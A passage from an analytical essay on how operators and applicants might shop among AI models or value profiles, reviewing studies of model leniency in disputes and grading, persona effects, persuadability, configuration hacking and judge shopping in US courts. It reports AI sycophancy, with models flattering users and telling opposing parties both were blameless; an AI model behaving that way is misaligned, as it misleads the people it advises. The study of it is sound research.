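| The designer gives each employer a different one | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| The designer gives every employer the middle one | 50% | 0% | 50% |
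| Employers choose, and all want the strictest | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Applicants choose, and all want the most lenient | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The middle profile keeps the average pass rate at 50%, but 20% of applicants who would have passed somewhere now fail everywhere, which is the harm critics of monoculture worry about. When employers choose, another 20% fail everywhere, and the average pass rate drops to 30%. When applicants choose, everyone who would have passed somewhere under the original mix still does, so the fear of universal rejection gives no reason to object. Employers might object strongly, since they would have to interview 70% of applicants.

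The arguments for one standard mostly support having a designer choose a single profile deliberately. A designer can compare profiles, ask the public about them and publish the reasons for picking one. If employers all drift to the strictest profile instead, its popularity shows that they like it but is little evidence that it is fair. Every applicant still faces the same pass mark, and is treated equally in that sense, but employers alone have set it.

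Hedden and Raghavan do offer an argument for letting firms choose. If all of a firm's rivals rely on one algorithm, the firm can profit by finding good candidates whom that algorithm overlooks, so competition should limit how bad a shared algorithm can get. This works when the algorithm is wrong about something firms care about, but it doesn't help someone like the borrower in the earlier loan example, because no rival with the same costs could profit by lending to her.

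A developer can offer many profiles without settling who chooses among them. If it published a thousand constitutions and let its customers pick, every insurer might pick the same one. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a representative council of 100 Americans, serving two-year terms after three months of training, approve several constitutions, and that the government buy only models that follow one of them. This would keep the most extreme profiles out of public offices. But an agency that wanted to refuse more claims could still buy a model that follows the strictest approved constitution, unless somebody else decided which one it got.

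## How much AI models and personas differ in what they decide

An agency can refuse more claims by switching models only if the models decide those claims differently. The difference also has to last, because an agency that tests a model in March needs it to behave the same way in June.

The evidence comes from ordinary commercial models and from personas written for purposes other than assigned diversity. The studies closest to real decisions are small, and the largest one uses invented requests.

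### Ninety-nine customer disputes

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which AI models decided 99 disputes between Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and its customers. Lemon's customers complain about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. The exchange sends some of these complaints to Kleros, an online platform where a randomly selected panel of crowdsourced jurors decides each one. Every model got the same instructions, including the decision rules the human jurors had used.

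| Model | Customer wins | Company wins | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 | 95% |

ChatGPT and Claude both sided with the company in at least 85% of cases, so the article's description of them as having opposite leanings is too strong. But a customer was more than four times as likely to win with Opus 4.7 as with ChatGPT. Opus 4.7 was also closer to the human jurors.

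Opus 4.8, the next version of Claude, agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 of the 99 cases. Ten of the other 11 changed from a win for the customer to a win for the company, and one changed the other way. The update removed most of the gap between Claude and ChatGPT. A consumer group that had negotiated for Claude because of its record would have lost most of the benefit, even if its contract stayed the same.

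The two versions differed mainly over the burden of proof, meaning which side loses when the evidence is incomplete. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication records linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. The money had gone to a legitimate payment processor, which Opus 4.8 took as a sign of a data breach elsewhere more than of a failure by Lemon. It also read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour.

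The two approaches differ on who should lose when evidence is missing, and neither is obviously wrong. Customers rarely have the records that show how a payment was authorised, so a strict burden of proof will usually help the company.

Because the sample is small, the true rate of customer wins could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 9% to 22% for Opus 4.7. The direction of the change between versions is more certain. If the update had made no real difference, the 11 changes would split as unevenly as ten to one only about 1% of the time. All the disputes came from one company, though, and other kinds of case might produce a different pattern.

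The article's authors also have an interest in the result. Federico Ast founded and runs Kleros, William George is its director of research, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros sells decisions made by panels, and the article recommends panels of several models. The authors have published the data, so others can check the counts.

### Steady models and divided physicians

A model that gives a different answer each time is useless to a shopper. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) found this instability when two models each ranked the same homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability twice, using real assessments. The correlation between a model's first and second rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. Because the records were confidential, the researchers could use only small models that ran on their own machines,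 with seven or eight billion parameters. In a separate test with public data, larger models chose between two households at a time. Their choices were steady when they were given the same pair again, but differed from one model to another.

The best evidence on more capable models comes from medicine. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Two physicians had to approve each dilemma, and they rejected 60 of the 110 candidates. Twelve models then answered every dilemma ten times, and 25 physicians answered once each.

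The models rarely changed their answers. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The physicians disagreed with one another much more. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of them, and the median disagreement was equivalent to an 18-to-7 split. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most, so asking one model repeatedly doesn't reproduce the range of opinion among physicians.

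Chandak and colleagues then estimated how much weight each model gave to four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. They labelled each recommendation as promoting, violating or neutral towards each value, and fitted the equation

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}$$

Here *p_i* is how often the model picks the first recommendation in case *i*. *Δ* measures how much better the first recommendation does on value *v* than the second, from −2 to 2, and *w_v* is the weight the model seems to give that value. Suppose the first recommendation respects the patient's wishes and the second overrides them, so that *Δ* for autonomy is 2. A weight of 0.5 would then add 1 to the left-hand side, enough to raise *p_i* from 50% to 73%. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

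Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1% and 12.8% for four of the models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro). The other eight models were no further from the group's overall profile than most individual physicians were. The models also differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. A hospital that wanted patients' wishes to count for less could probably achieve this by choosing one of those four models.

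In further tests of three models, rewording the dilemmas made little difference. The models changed their recommendation in fewer than 9% of cases, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. The rate rose to 23% when the researchers reversed the values at stake, so the models were evidently responding to more than the phrasing.

The exact profiles are less certain, because when other physicians relabelled the recommendations, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value and only two kept the same order for all four values. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed less. The physicians were volunteers recruited mainly through US academic medical centres, and OpenAI paid for part of the research. Chandak and colleagues also warn that each profile applies only to the version they tested.

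### Differences between developers

Models from different developers also give different advice about work. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* reports a test that asked eight models, in variations of one dilemma, whether to formally report a colleague in a responsible job who shows signs of impairment or handle the matter informally. Mistral never recommended a formal report, even when patients or airline passengers might be in danger, while Gemini moved quickly to formal intervention as the risk rose. Telling the models that the user had a formal duty to report made little difference once the level of danger was clear, so a written rule may not be enough to override a model's tendency.

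Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences on a much larger scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They randomly chose pairs of values from a set of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and generated more than 300,000 requests in which a model would struggle to satisfy both values in a pair. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and another model scored how strongly each response favoured or opposed each value, from 0 to 6.

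At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 of the requests, and on over 70,000 the disagreement was much stronger. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Across the requests with the most disagreement, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 emphasized emotional depth more.

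These counts are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the requests were designed to make values conflict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude models did most of the scoring and that the list of values came from Claude's conversations, either of which could have biased the results. Most of the requests were also for advice or a piece of writing rather than a ruling on somebody's claim.

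Knowing who developed a model only partly predicts how the model decides. Some models expressed business effectiveness as a value 4.5 times as often as others, with no clear pattern by company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed strongly on more than 9,000 distinct requests, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did so on almost 22,000.

A model that is stricter than others overall can still be more lenient in particular cases. Zhang and colleagues had three models check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 48%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected about 36%. Sonnet rejected a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, while o3 accepted it. But Sonnet accepted an explanation of how banks assess loans, which o3 rejected because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Someone looking for a model that is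 lenient about loans would therefore learn little from how strict it is about school science.

Differences in leniency are clearer in grading, which is a narrower task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 ways of using AI to grade answers, with different models, prompts and rating scales. They were 96.5% accurate on average. Changing the model altered accuracy by an average of only 1.2 percentage points but altered leniency, the tendency to err towards accepting an answer, by 23.2 points. On items where the graders nearly all agreed, the leniency rate was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two graders can therefore be almost equally accurate but make mistakes in opposite directions. An operator could pick the stricter one and truthfully say that it was about as accurate as the other.

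### What an operator can change without changing models

An operator can also change a model's decisions through its settings. INSEAD Knowledge reports that switching Mistral to a thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, changed its advice in a dangerous aviation scenario from informal handling to immediate escalation. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found in its experiments that turning on thinking cut the average approval rate from 54% to 25%.

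The same paper tested the effect of showing a model three past cases along with the new one, as an agency might do to keep its decisions consistent. The table gives the approval rate for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on cases under nine public policies.

| Recorded outcome of the three past cases | Their facts favoured approval | Their facts favoured denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| No outcome shown | 33% | 59% |
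| Denied | 6% | 29% |

Showing past approvals instead of past denials raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points on average, and by 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Stronger past cases, however, made approval of the new case less likely, perhaps because the new case looked weak by comparison.

An operator who couldn't choose its profile could still choose which past cases the model sees. That alone might shift decisions by about as much as the gap between the strictest and most lenient profiles in the five-profile example. The experiments used close cases, so the effect across all applications would be smaller. But if a designer fixes the profile and lets the operator supply everything else, the operator can still change how the AI decides.

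### Whether personas differ in substance

The studies so far compare different models or settings, but a designer might prefer to put several personas on one model. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) built seventeen characters that shared the same model, tools and memory settings, and differed only in a written description of who they were and how they behaved. Each answered 15 standard prompts on topics such as emotional support and ethical judgment.

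Brennan and Cheong compared two characters that sounded very different but gave similar advice. One was sceptical, with a description that treated humour as resistance to exploitation, and the other was warm and earnest. When asked about a coworker who kept taking credit for the user's work, both advised a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly the same words. Only the sceptic added that the user should collect evidence and take it to a manager if necessary. On a second prompt, about a friend's weak novel, the characters gave eight different pieces of advice between them. Both gave five of these, and the other three added to the shared advice without contradicting it.

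All the characters answered factual questions correctly. They differed mainly in how much they said. Only one, written as an advanced physics student, volunteered that 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't exactly equal 0.3 in the arithmetic most computers use.

Someone who switched between these two characters would mostly get the same recommendation, though the conversation would differ. The evidence is limited, because each character answered each prompt only once, in a single long conversation, and often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Brennan and Cheong call the observations illustrative. Advice also leaves room for minor additions, but a benefit claim has only two outcomes, so a small difference in emphasis could decide a close claim.

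Personas can affect a model's decisions more when their descriptions say what to prioritise. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Each model played twelve jurors, whose politics ranged evenly from very conservative to very liberal. The juror's ideology strongly affected how serious a crime the model found the defendant guilty of. Jurors were also generally harsher towards defendants whose background was opposite to their own. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which a persona's politics or culture shifted a model's moral decisions.

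Personas make less difference when a question has a correct answer. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models grade answers while playing strict, lenient and other personas. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B changed by only 0.08% across all six personas. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost about ten points of accuracy under the lenient persona because it accepted wrong answers that showed a reasonable attempt. This suggests that, in benefits decisions, a good model with a lenient persona would still read a medical report correctly but might excuse a late form.

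Brennan and Cheong reached a similar view while designing six personas to search an archive of about 6,900 documents. They first planned to use named characters, but realised that a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner would probably run almost the same search, so they replaced the characters with rules about what to look for and what to ignore. One persona looks for networks of collaborators and gives low priority to work by a single author, even when it is central to the topic. A designer of value profiles would likewise need to write rules about deadlines and missing evidence, since a personality alone may change very little.

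An agency could also lose its assigned diversity by accident, without any shopping. When the archive system moved to new software, three of its six personas disappeared and three that nobody had specified took their place, apparently generated by an AI coding assistant.

### Arguing with an AI judge

If a good argument can easily change an AI's decision, knowing its leanings is less useful. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how easily arguments change models' decisions, using 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups of similar or different models acted as judges.

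The experiment assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. Suttle and Lillis defined persuadability for a pair of advocates as

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, *p* is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

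A judge can score low on this measure because it sticks to a considered view, or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To distinguish the two, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in which the judges read the two sides. GPT-5 Nano with minimal reasoning had seemed hardest to persuade, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials after the swap, compared with only 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

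Each judge also saw an argument for one side only, against the decision it had reached without any arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7% to 11% of trials, and Qwen3-32B in up to 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was harder to predict. With a large thinking budget, it changed its decision in 11% of trials when it saw only the new argument, but in 55% when the conversation also included its earlier decision.

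A judge's leaning is therefore more useful to a shopper if the judge is hard to persuade, like Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a shopper may also choose a judge because it is easy to persuade. A company with much better advocates than its customers would want a judge that is strongly influenced by skilled advocacy. In this experiment, the strongest advocate beat the weakest about 90% of the time before DeepSeek's chat model and 66% before Gemini 3 Pro with a small thinking budget. A benefit applicant, who usually has no opponent, might also prefer a profile that is easily persuaded by one-sided arguments.

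But pleading doesn't always help. In Wu's simulated trials, adding a statement from the defendant left roughly 70% to 80% of verdicts unchanged for most models, and it made the average verdict slightly harsher for 15 of the 20. The legal appeals were also deliberately hard cases, and arguments should have less effect on routine claims where one answer is clearly right.

### Which differences a shopper could exploit

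Differences in leniency between models are the easiest to exploit. They can be large in close cases, and a capable model usually decides the same case the same way. An operator would need at most about 100 past cases for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one between ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7. A gap as small as the one between ChatGPT and Opus 4.8 would take about 1,500. Large lenders and insurers have that many past cases, unlike a customer with one dispute.

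The advantage may last only until the next update. Operators can retest each new version on the same files, or stay on the old one while the vendor still offers it. Applicants usually have no control over the version and may not know which one decides their case. They would also need evidence about their own kind of claim, since a model that is strict about one subject can be lenient about another.

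A shopper would gain little from personas that differ only in manner, though an applicant with a borderline case might still try several.

Assigned value profiles would be easier to exploit than the differences among today's models, because a designer would try to keep the profiles distinct and stable across updates. Nobody planned the differences among today's models, and an update can remove them.

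## What operators and applicants pick when they can choose

People who can choose their AI may converge on one profile or spread across several. In the five-profile example, the result depended on whether the choosers wanted the same thing. How much real choosers agree on what they want probably differs among people seeking advice, applicants seeking approval and operators seeking a particular result. The evidence is strongest for advice and weakest for applications.

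### People seeking advice

Many people like an adviser who takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users too much. On average, the 11 leading models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against every poster, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

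The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in such a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a critical AI. Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. After the live conversations, those who had talked to the supportive AI felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

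Each participant met only one kind of AI, so these experiments don't show which one people would pick if they had tried both. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to a real choice. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%, which gives an effective number of about 2.5 AIs out of a possible three, far from a collapse onto one.

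A single choice after a short trial may understate how strongly people prefer an AI that agrees with them. In a separate three-week study by the same team, people who talked to a sycophantic AI every other day felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than among people with a neutral AI. That could produce the slow drift in the worked example, but the participants couldn't switch between AIs, so the study didn't measure drift.

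There also seems to be a limit to how much agreement people want. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

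These results are compatible if people like moderate agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an extremely agreeable one. The subject probably matters too. Someone who has just argued with a sister may want support, while someone dividing savings between shares and bonds may mostly want information. But a shared taste for moderate agreement could still lead most users to the same AI.

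AI companies could respond to this taste by making their models more agreeable, as some judges changed their procedures to attract plaintiffs. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs of this by sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. Cheng and colleagues still argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users reward it.

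### One AI that agrees with everybody

A sycophantic AI doesn't have a value profile in the usual sense, because its verdict depends on who is asking. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, gave four open models pairs of posts in which opposing parties described the same quarrel. In 62.9% of pairs, on average, the models told each party they were not in the wrong.

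If all users moved to an AI like this, the effective number of profiles would be 1, but users would still hear many different views between them, mostly their own. A designer who had assigned five advisers with different values would have lost control of the proportions as completely as if everyone had chosen the same strict or lenient adviser.

Developers can reduce this behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained each model to prefer replies that it judged acceptable to everyone in a conflict. The share of pairs in which the model told both parties they were blameless fell to 26.6%. Warning users seems less effective. The paper cites research in which labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic AI but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. Labels might still affect which AI people choose, but would do little for those who stayed with the sycophantic one.

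### Where tastes differ

People disagree much more about an AI's style than about its ability. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, studied votes from LMArena, a website where users enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A simplified version of Caoui's equation for how much user *i* likes an answer is

$$U_i = \sum_k \beta_{ik}\, x_k + \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

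Here *x_k* measures feature *k* of the answer or of the model behind it, and *β_ik* is how much this user likes that feature. *ξ* is the model's other qualities, and *ε_i* is chance. Caoui estimated the average taste for each feature and how much users' tastes vary around it. Caoui assumed that tastes follow a bell curve, so these two numbers imply roughly what share of users like each feature in answers to a typical request.

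| Feature | Average taste | Spread (standard deviation) | Implied share who like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on tests of ability | 0.341 | 0.075 | Nearly 100% |
| Longer answers | 0.694 | 1.098 | 74% |
| Upbeat tone instead of neutral | 0.054 | 0.432 | 55% |
| Emojis | 0.093 | 1.176 | 53% |
| Assertive tone instead of neutral | −0.044 | 0.300 | 44% |

Almost all users prefer a more capable model, but they split nearly in half over tone. Caoui gives the example of OpenAI releasing the more capable GPT-5, then bringing back GPT-4o because many users preferred the older model's style.

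LMArena's users are more technically minded than most people, and they can vote without paying or giving up a familiar product. Their votes also didn't affect whether they got a loan or a benefit. The study is therefore evidence that people sort by style, but it can't show whether they would sort by values when a decision affected them.

An older dataset includes more conversations about values. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries rate 21 models in late 2023, often while discussing something controversial or personally important. Participants largely agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided over whether an AI needed to match their values, rating this 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

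In the US sample, even the most popular model won only 45% of the contests in which it appeared, usually against three others. Rankings also varied by region. One Mistral model placed seven positions higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and one Llama model placed seven positions lower among those from Asia. The models are now obsolete, and the researchers had told them to keep answers to 50 words, so the rankings are a poor guide to current products, but the disagreement between people is more likely to have lasted.

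### Applicants seeking approval

None of these studies observed applicants choosing an employer, lender or agency because of the AI it used. The argument that applicants would converge rests mainly on their incentives, since nearly everyone who applies for a loan wants to get it. Cheng and colleagues also cite research finding that people consider an algorithm fairer and more trustworthy when it decides in their favour. A lenient profile might therefore gain a reputation for fairness as well as for approving applicants.

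But applicants usually choose other things along with the AI, such as loan terms. Suppose one lender approves 70% of similar borrowers and offers a loan worth $1,000 to them after interest, while another approves 50% and offers a loan worth $1,600. A borrower who can apply only once would do better with the stricter lender, where the expected benefit is $800 rather than $700.

Job-seekers often don't have to choose, because they can apply to many employers. Every profile would then stay in use, as with re-drawing, but the lenient ones would produce more of the approvals.

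A lender could run an experiment to measure what applicants choose. It would tell a random half of its applicants how often each of two AI profiles approves people in similar circumstances, then let them pick one. It would assign the other half to a profile at random. The loan terms would have to be identical. With about 200 choosers, the experiment would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60:40 preference from an even split, but measuring how much applicants gained by choosing would require more people.

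The lender could also vary the profiles' tone separately from their leniency. If applicants accepted a lower chance of approval to deal with an AI they liked, that would be evidence of sorting. If they chose the lenient profile whatever its tone, the forecast of convergence would look much stronger.

Researchers could also track applications to employers before and after a change of screening model, using employers that kept their old model as a control group. This would be closer to ordinary behaviour, but it would work only if applicants knew about the change.

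### Operators seeking a result

Operators can test many models before choosing one, and research on data analysis shows how much this can help someone who wants a particular answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines social scientists' use of AI to label text. A researcher might have a model label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The researcher's choice of model or prompt can change the conclusion.

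Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and several reasonable prompts for each task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the results with those from human labels. They defined two measures:

$$\text{Risk} = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\mathbf{1}[\hat{\theta}(\phi) \neq \theta^*]\big]$$

$$\text{Feasibility of } \theta' = \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, \phi \in \Phi : \hat{\theta}(\phi) = \theta'\big]$$

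A configuration *φ* is one combination of model, prompt and settings, and *Φ* is the set of reasonable configurations. The conclusion that *φ* produces is *θ̂(φ)*, the correct conclusion is *θ\**, and a false conclusion that somebody wants is *θ′*. Risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion when a researcher picks a configuration at random. Feasibility is 1 if at least one configuration produces *θ′*, and 0 otherwise.

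The risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Deliberately choosing a configuration had a much larger effect. When there was no real difference between two groups, at least one configuration produced a statistically significant one in 94.4% of cases. When there was a real difference, a researcher could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%. A researcher restricted to the seven best models could still invent a difference in 69.7% of cases and hide one in 68.1%.

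The models tended to make the same errors, which gave a researcher fewer different results to choose from. The seven best models each found a false difference about 27% of the time, and with at least five prompts per task there were 35 or more configurations to try. If their errors had been independent, at least one configuration would have found a false difference almost every time. In practice, no configuration found one in about 30% of cases. The same correlation can be a weakness when many employers rely on the models.

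This is the closest measured parallel to an operator shopping for a profile. A researcher can easily try every configuration, defend any of them as reasonable and report only the one that gave the desired answer. A lender with old loan files is in much the same position. A company auditing whether its interviewers treated women worse could use AI to label the interview notes, then keep the configuration that found no significant gap.

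The parallel is imperfect. A statistical conclusion can change when a few labels do, especially if the result is near the significance threshold, whereas a lender needs a model that shifts many individual decisions. Baumann and colleagues could also compare each conclusion with a correct one, while two value profiles can disagree without either being wrong. The best models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are well behind current ones. And feasibility measures what a dishonest researcher could do, not how often researchers do it.

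People who shop for results won't necessarily converge on one configuration. Two researchers who wanted opposite conclusions would pick different ones, so more than one would stay in use even though each researcher got the desired answer. Lenders are more likely to converge because they share an interest in avoiding losses. Caoui cites work by Demirer and colleagues finding that most firms use one model for the vast majority of their AI work, although no model dominates every kind of work. A market could therefore look diverse as a whole while most insurers used the same model for claims.

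### A model that nobody uses

A new option can affect people even if nobody picks it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, call one version of this the Poisoned Apple effect. They used records of about 80,000 simulated games in which 13 AI models bargained, traded or tried to persuade each other. In their analysis, two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to act for them, and a regulator chooses the market rules, such as how much the parties know about each other and how many rounds they can negotiate.

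One bargaining case begins with four available models. The regulator wants the fairest outcome, so it works out which models Alice and Bob would choose under each set of rules, looking for an equilibrium where neither party would do better if only that party switched models. The best rules give a fairness score of 1.00, with payoffs of 0.49 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob.

Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob can use too. Under the existing rules, Alice would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that score 0.990 for fairness. Neither party uses the fifth model under these rules, but Alice's payoff rises to 0.52 and Bob's falls to 0.46. The new model helps Alice only because the regulator changed the rules to prevent the drop to 0.976.

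Shapira and colleagues compared markets before and after a release more than 50,000 times. Many releases helped one party and hurt the other. Up to about three in ten of these cases followed the Poisoned Apple pattern, depending on the game type and the regulator's aim. The regulator's old rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of releases. These figures come from simulated games with two parties and a regulator that can calculate every outcome, so they don't show how often the effect occurs in real markets.

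Something similar could happen with value profiles. Suppose a vendor added an extremely lenient profile to an agency's menu, and the agency responded by ending applicants' right to choose. Nobody would use the new profile, but applicants who had benefited from choosing would be worse off. An analyst couldn't identify the cause from the effective number of profiles, because the new profile's share of cases would be zero throughout.

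When Shapira and colleagues let the regulator ban one model as well as change the rules, the Poisoned Apple pattern became more common in every type of game. In bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, the pattern's share of the cases where one party gained and the other lost rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. Releasing a new model could now change which model the regulator banned as well as which rules it chose, and banning the new model wasn't always the best response. The pattern became rarer only when the regulator could ban enough models to remove most of the threats.

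## How courts' assignment rules have held up against judge shopping

US courts have tried to stop litigants from picking their judge by drawing judges from larger groups and by punishing lawyers who refile to get a new draw. Some courts declined to adopt such rules. Where the rules were in place, parties often found an exception or went to another court.

### A national policy that courts can decline

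In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, said that a court should draw the judge from its whole district when a suit seeks to block or compel enforcement of a state law statewide or a federal law nationwide. The policy also covers regulations and executive orders. U.S. Courts explained that having a judge from the nearest courthouse matters less when a ruling could affect a whole state or the country.

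The Judicial Conference's policy leaves out most litigation. For example, a dispute between two companies can still stay with a division's only judge. The Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) excludes criminal cases, and its drafters did not specifically consider bankruptcy, where a few judges had received most of the largest cases. For patent suits, it offers only the general advice that courts should avoid making it likely that a case will go to a particular judge.

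A plaintiff could try to get around the policy by filing a complaint in a single-judge division and waiting until the judge is assigned to request a nationwide order. The guidance therefore suggests that if the plaintiff adds such a request within 30 days, or before the case has made significant progress, the judge should return the case for random reassignment across the district. A plaintiff who waited until the case was well under way might still keep the judge.

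A bigger weakness is that federal law lets each district divide its own work. Within days of announcing the policy, the Conference clarified that it was a recommendation, according to the ABA Journal's *Forum shopping happens*. The Northern District of Texas, which has 11 judges and seven divisions, declined to follow it. Chief Judge David Godbey wrote to Senator Chuck Schumer on 29 March that its judges had met and their consensus was to change nothing. Mitch McConnell and two other Republican senators had urged the district to make its own decision, and James Ho, a federal appeals judge, attributed the policy to political pressure.

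Distance alone doesn't seem to stop a court from assigning cases across a whole district. In *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness*, Shanor (2023) and the Brennan Center for Justice asked the federal courts for a binding rule. The proposal points out that two large districts with many divisions, the Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri, already draw judges from the whole district for all their cases.

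### The Justice Department in North Texas

Conservative groups had long brought cases to the Northern District of Texas, and by 2026 the Justice Department was increasingly doing the same. In a KERA News interview, *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026), Mattathias Schwartz discussed a New York Times report on the court and O'Connor, who succeeded Godbey as chief judge. Schwartz said the Trump administration objects when individual judges block its policies but seeks sweeping rulings in its favour from individual judges in North Texas.

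In some of these cases the two sides wanted the same result. In June 2025 the department sued Texas over a 2001 state law that helped immigrant students attend university. The department filed in Wichita Falls, where O'Connor is the only district judge. ProPublica reports that the state's attorney general joined the department in a motion within hours. A year later Texas sued the department over an immigration rule. According to Talking Points Memo's *One Quick Trick*, 68 minutes after Texas filed, the two sides jointly asked for the order Texas wanted. O'Connor granted much of it 278 minutes after the filing.

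Such cases weaken any remedy that depends on an objection. In 2023 the American Bar Association urged courts to draw a new judge from the whole district if any party to such a suit objected to a predictable assignment. Neither Texas nor the department had a reason to object, and the people who stood to lose from the ruling weren't parties.

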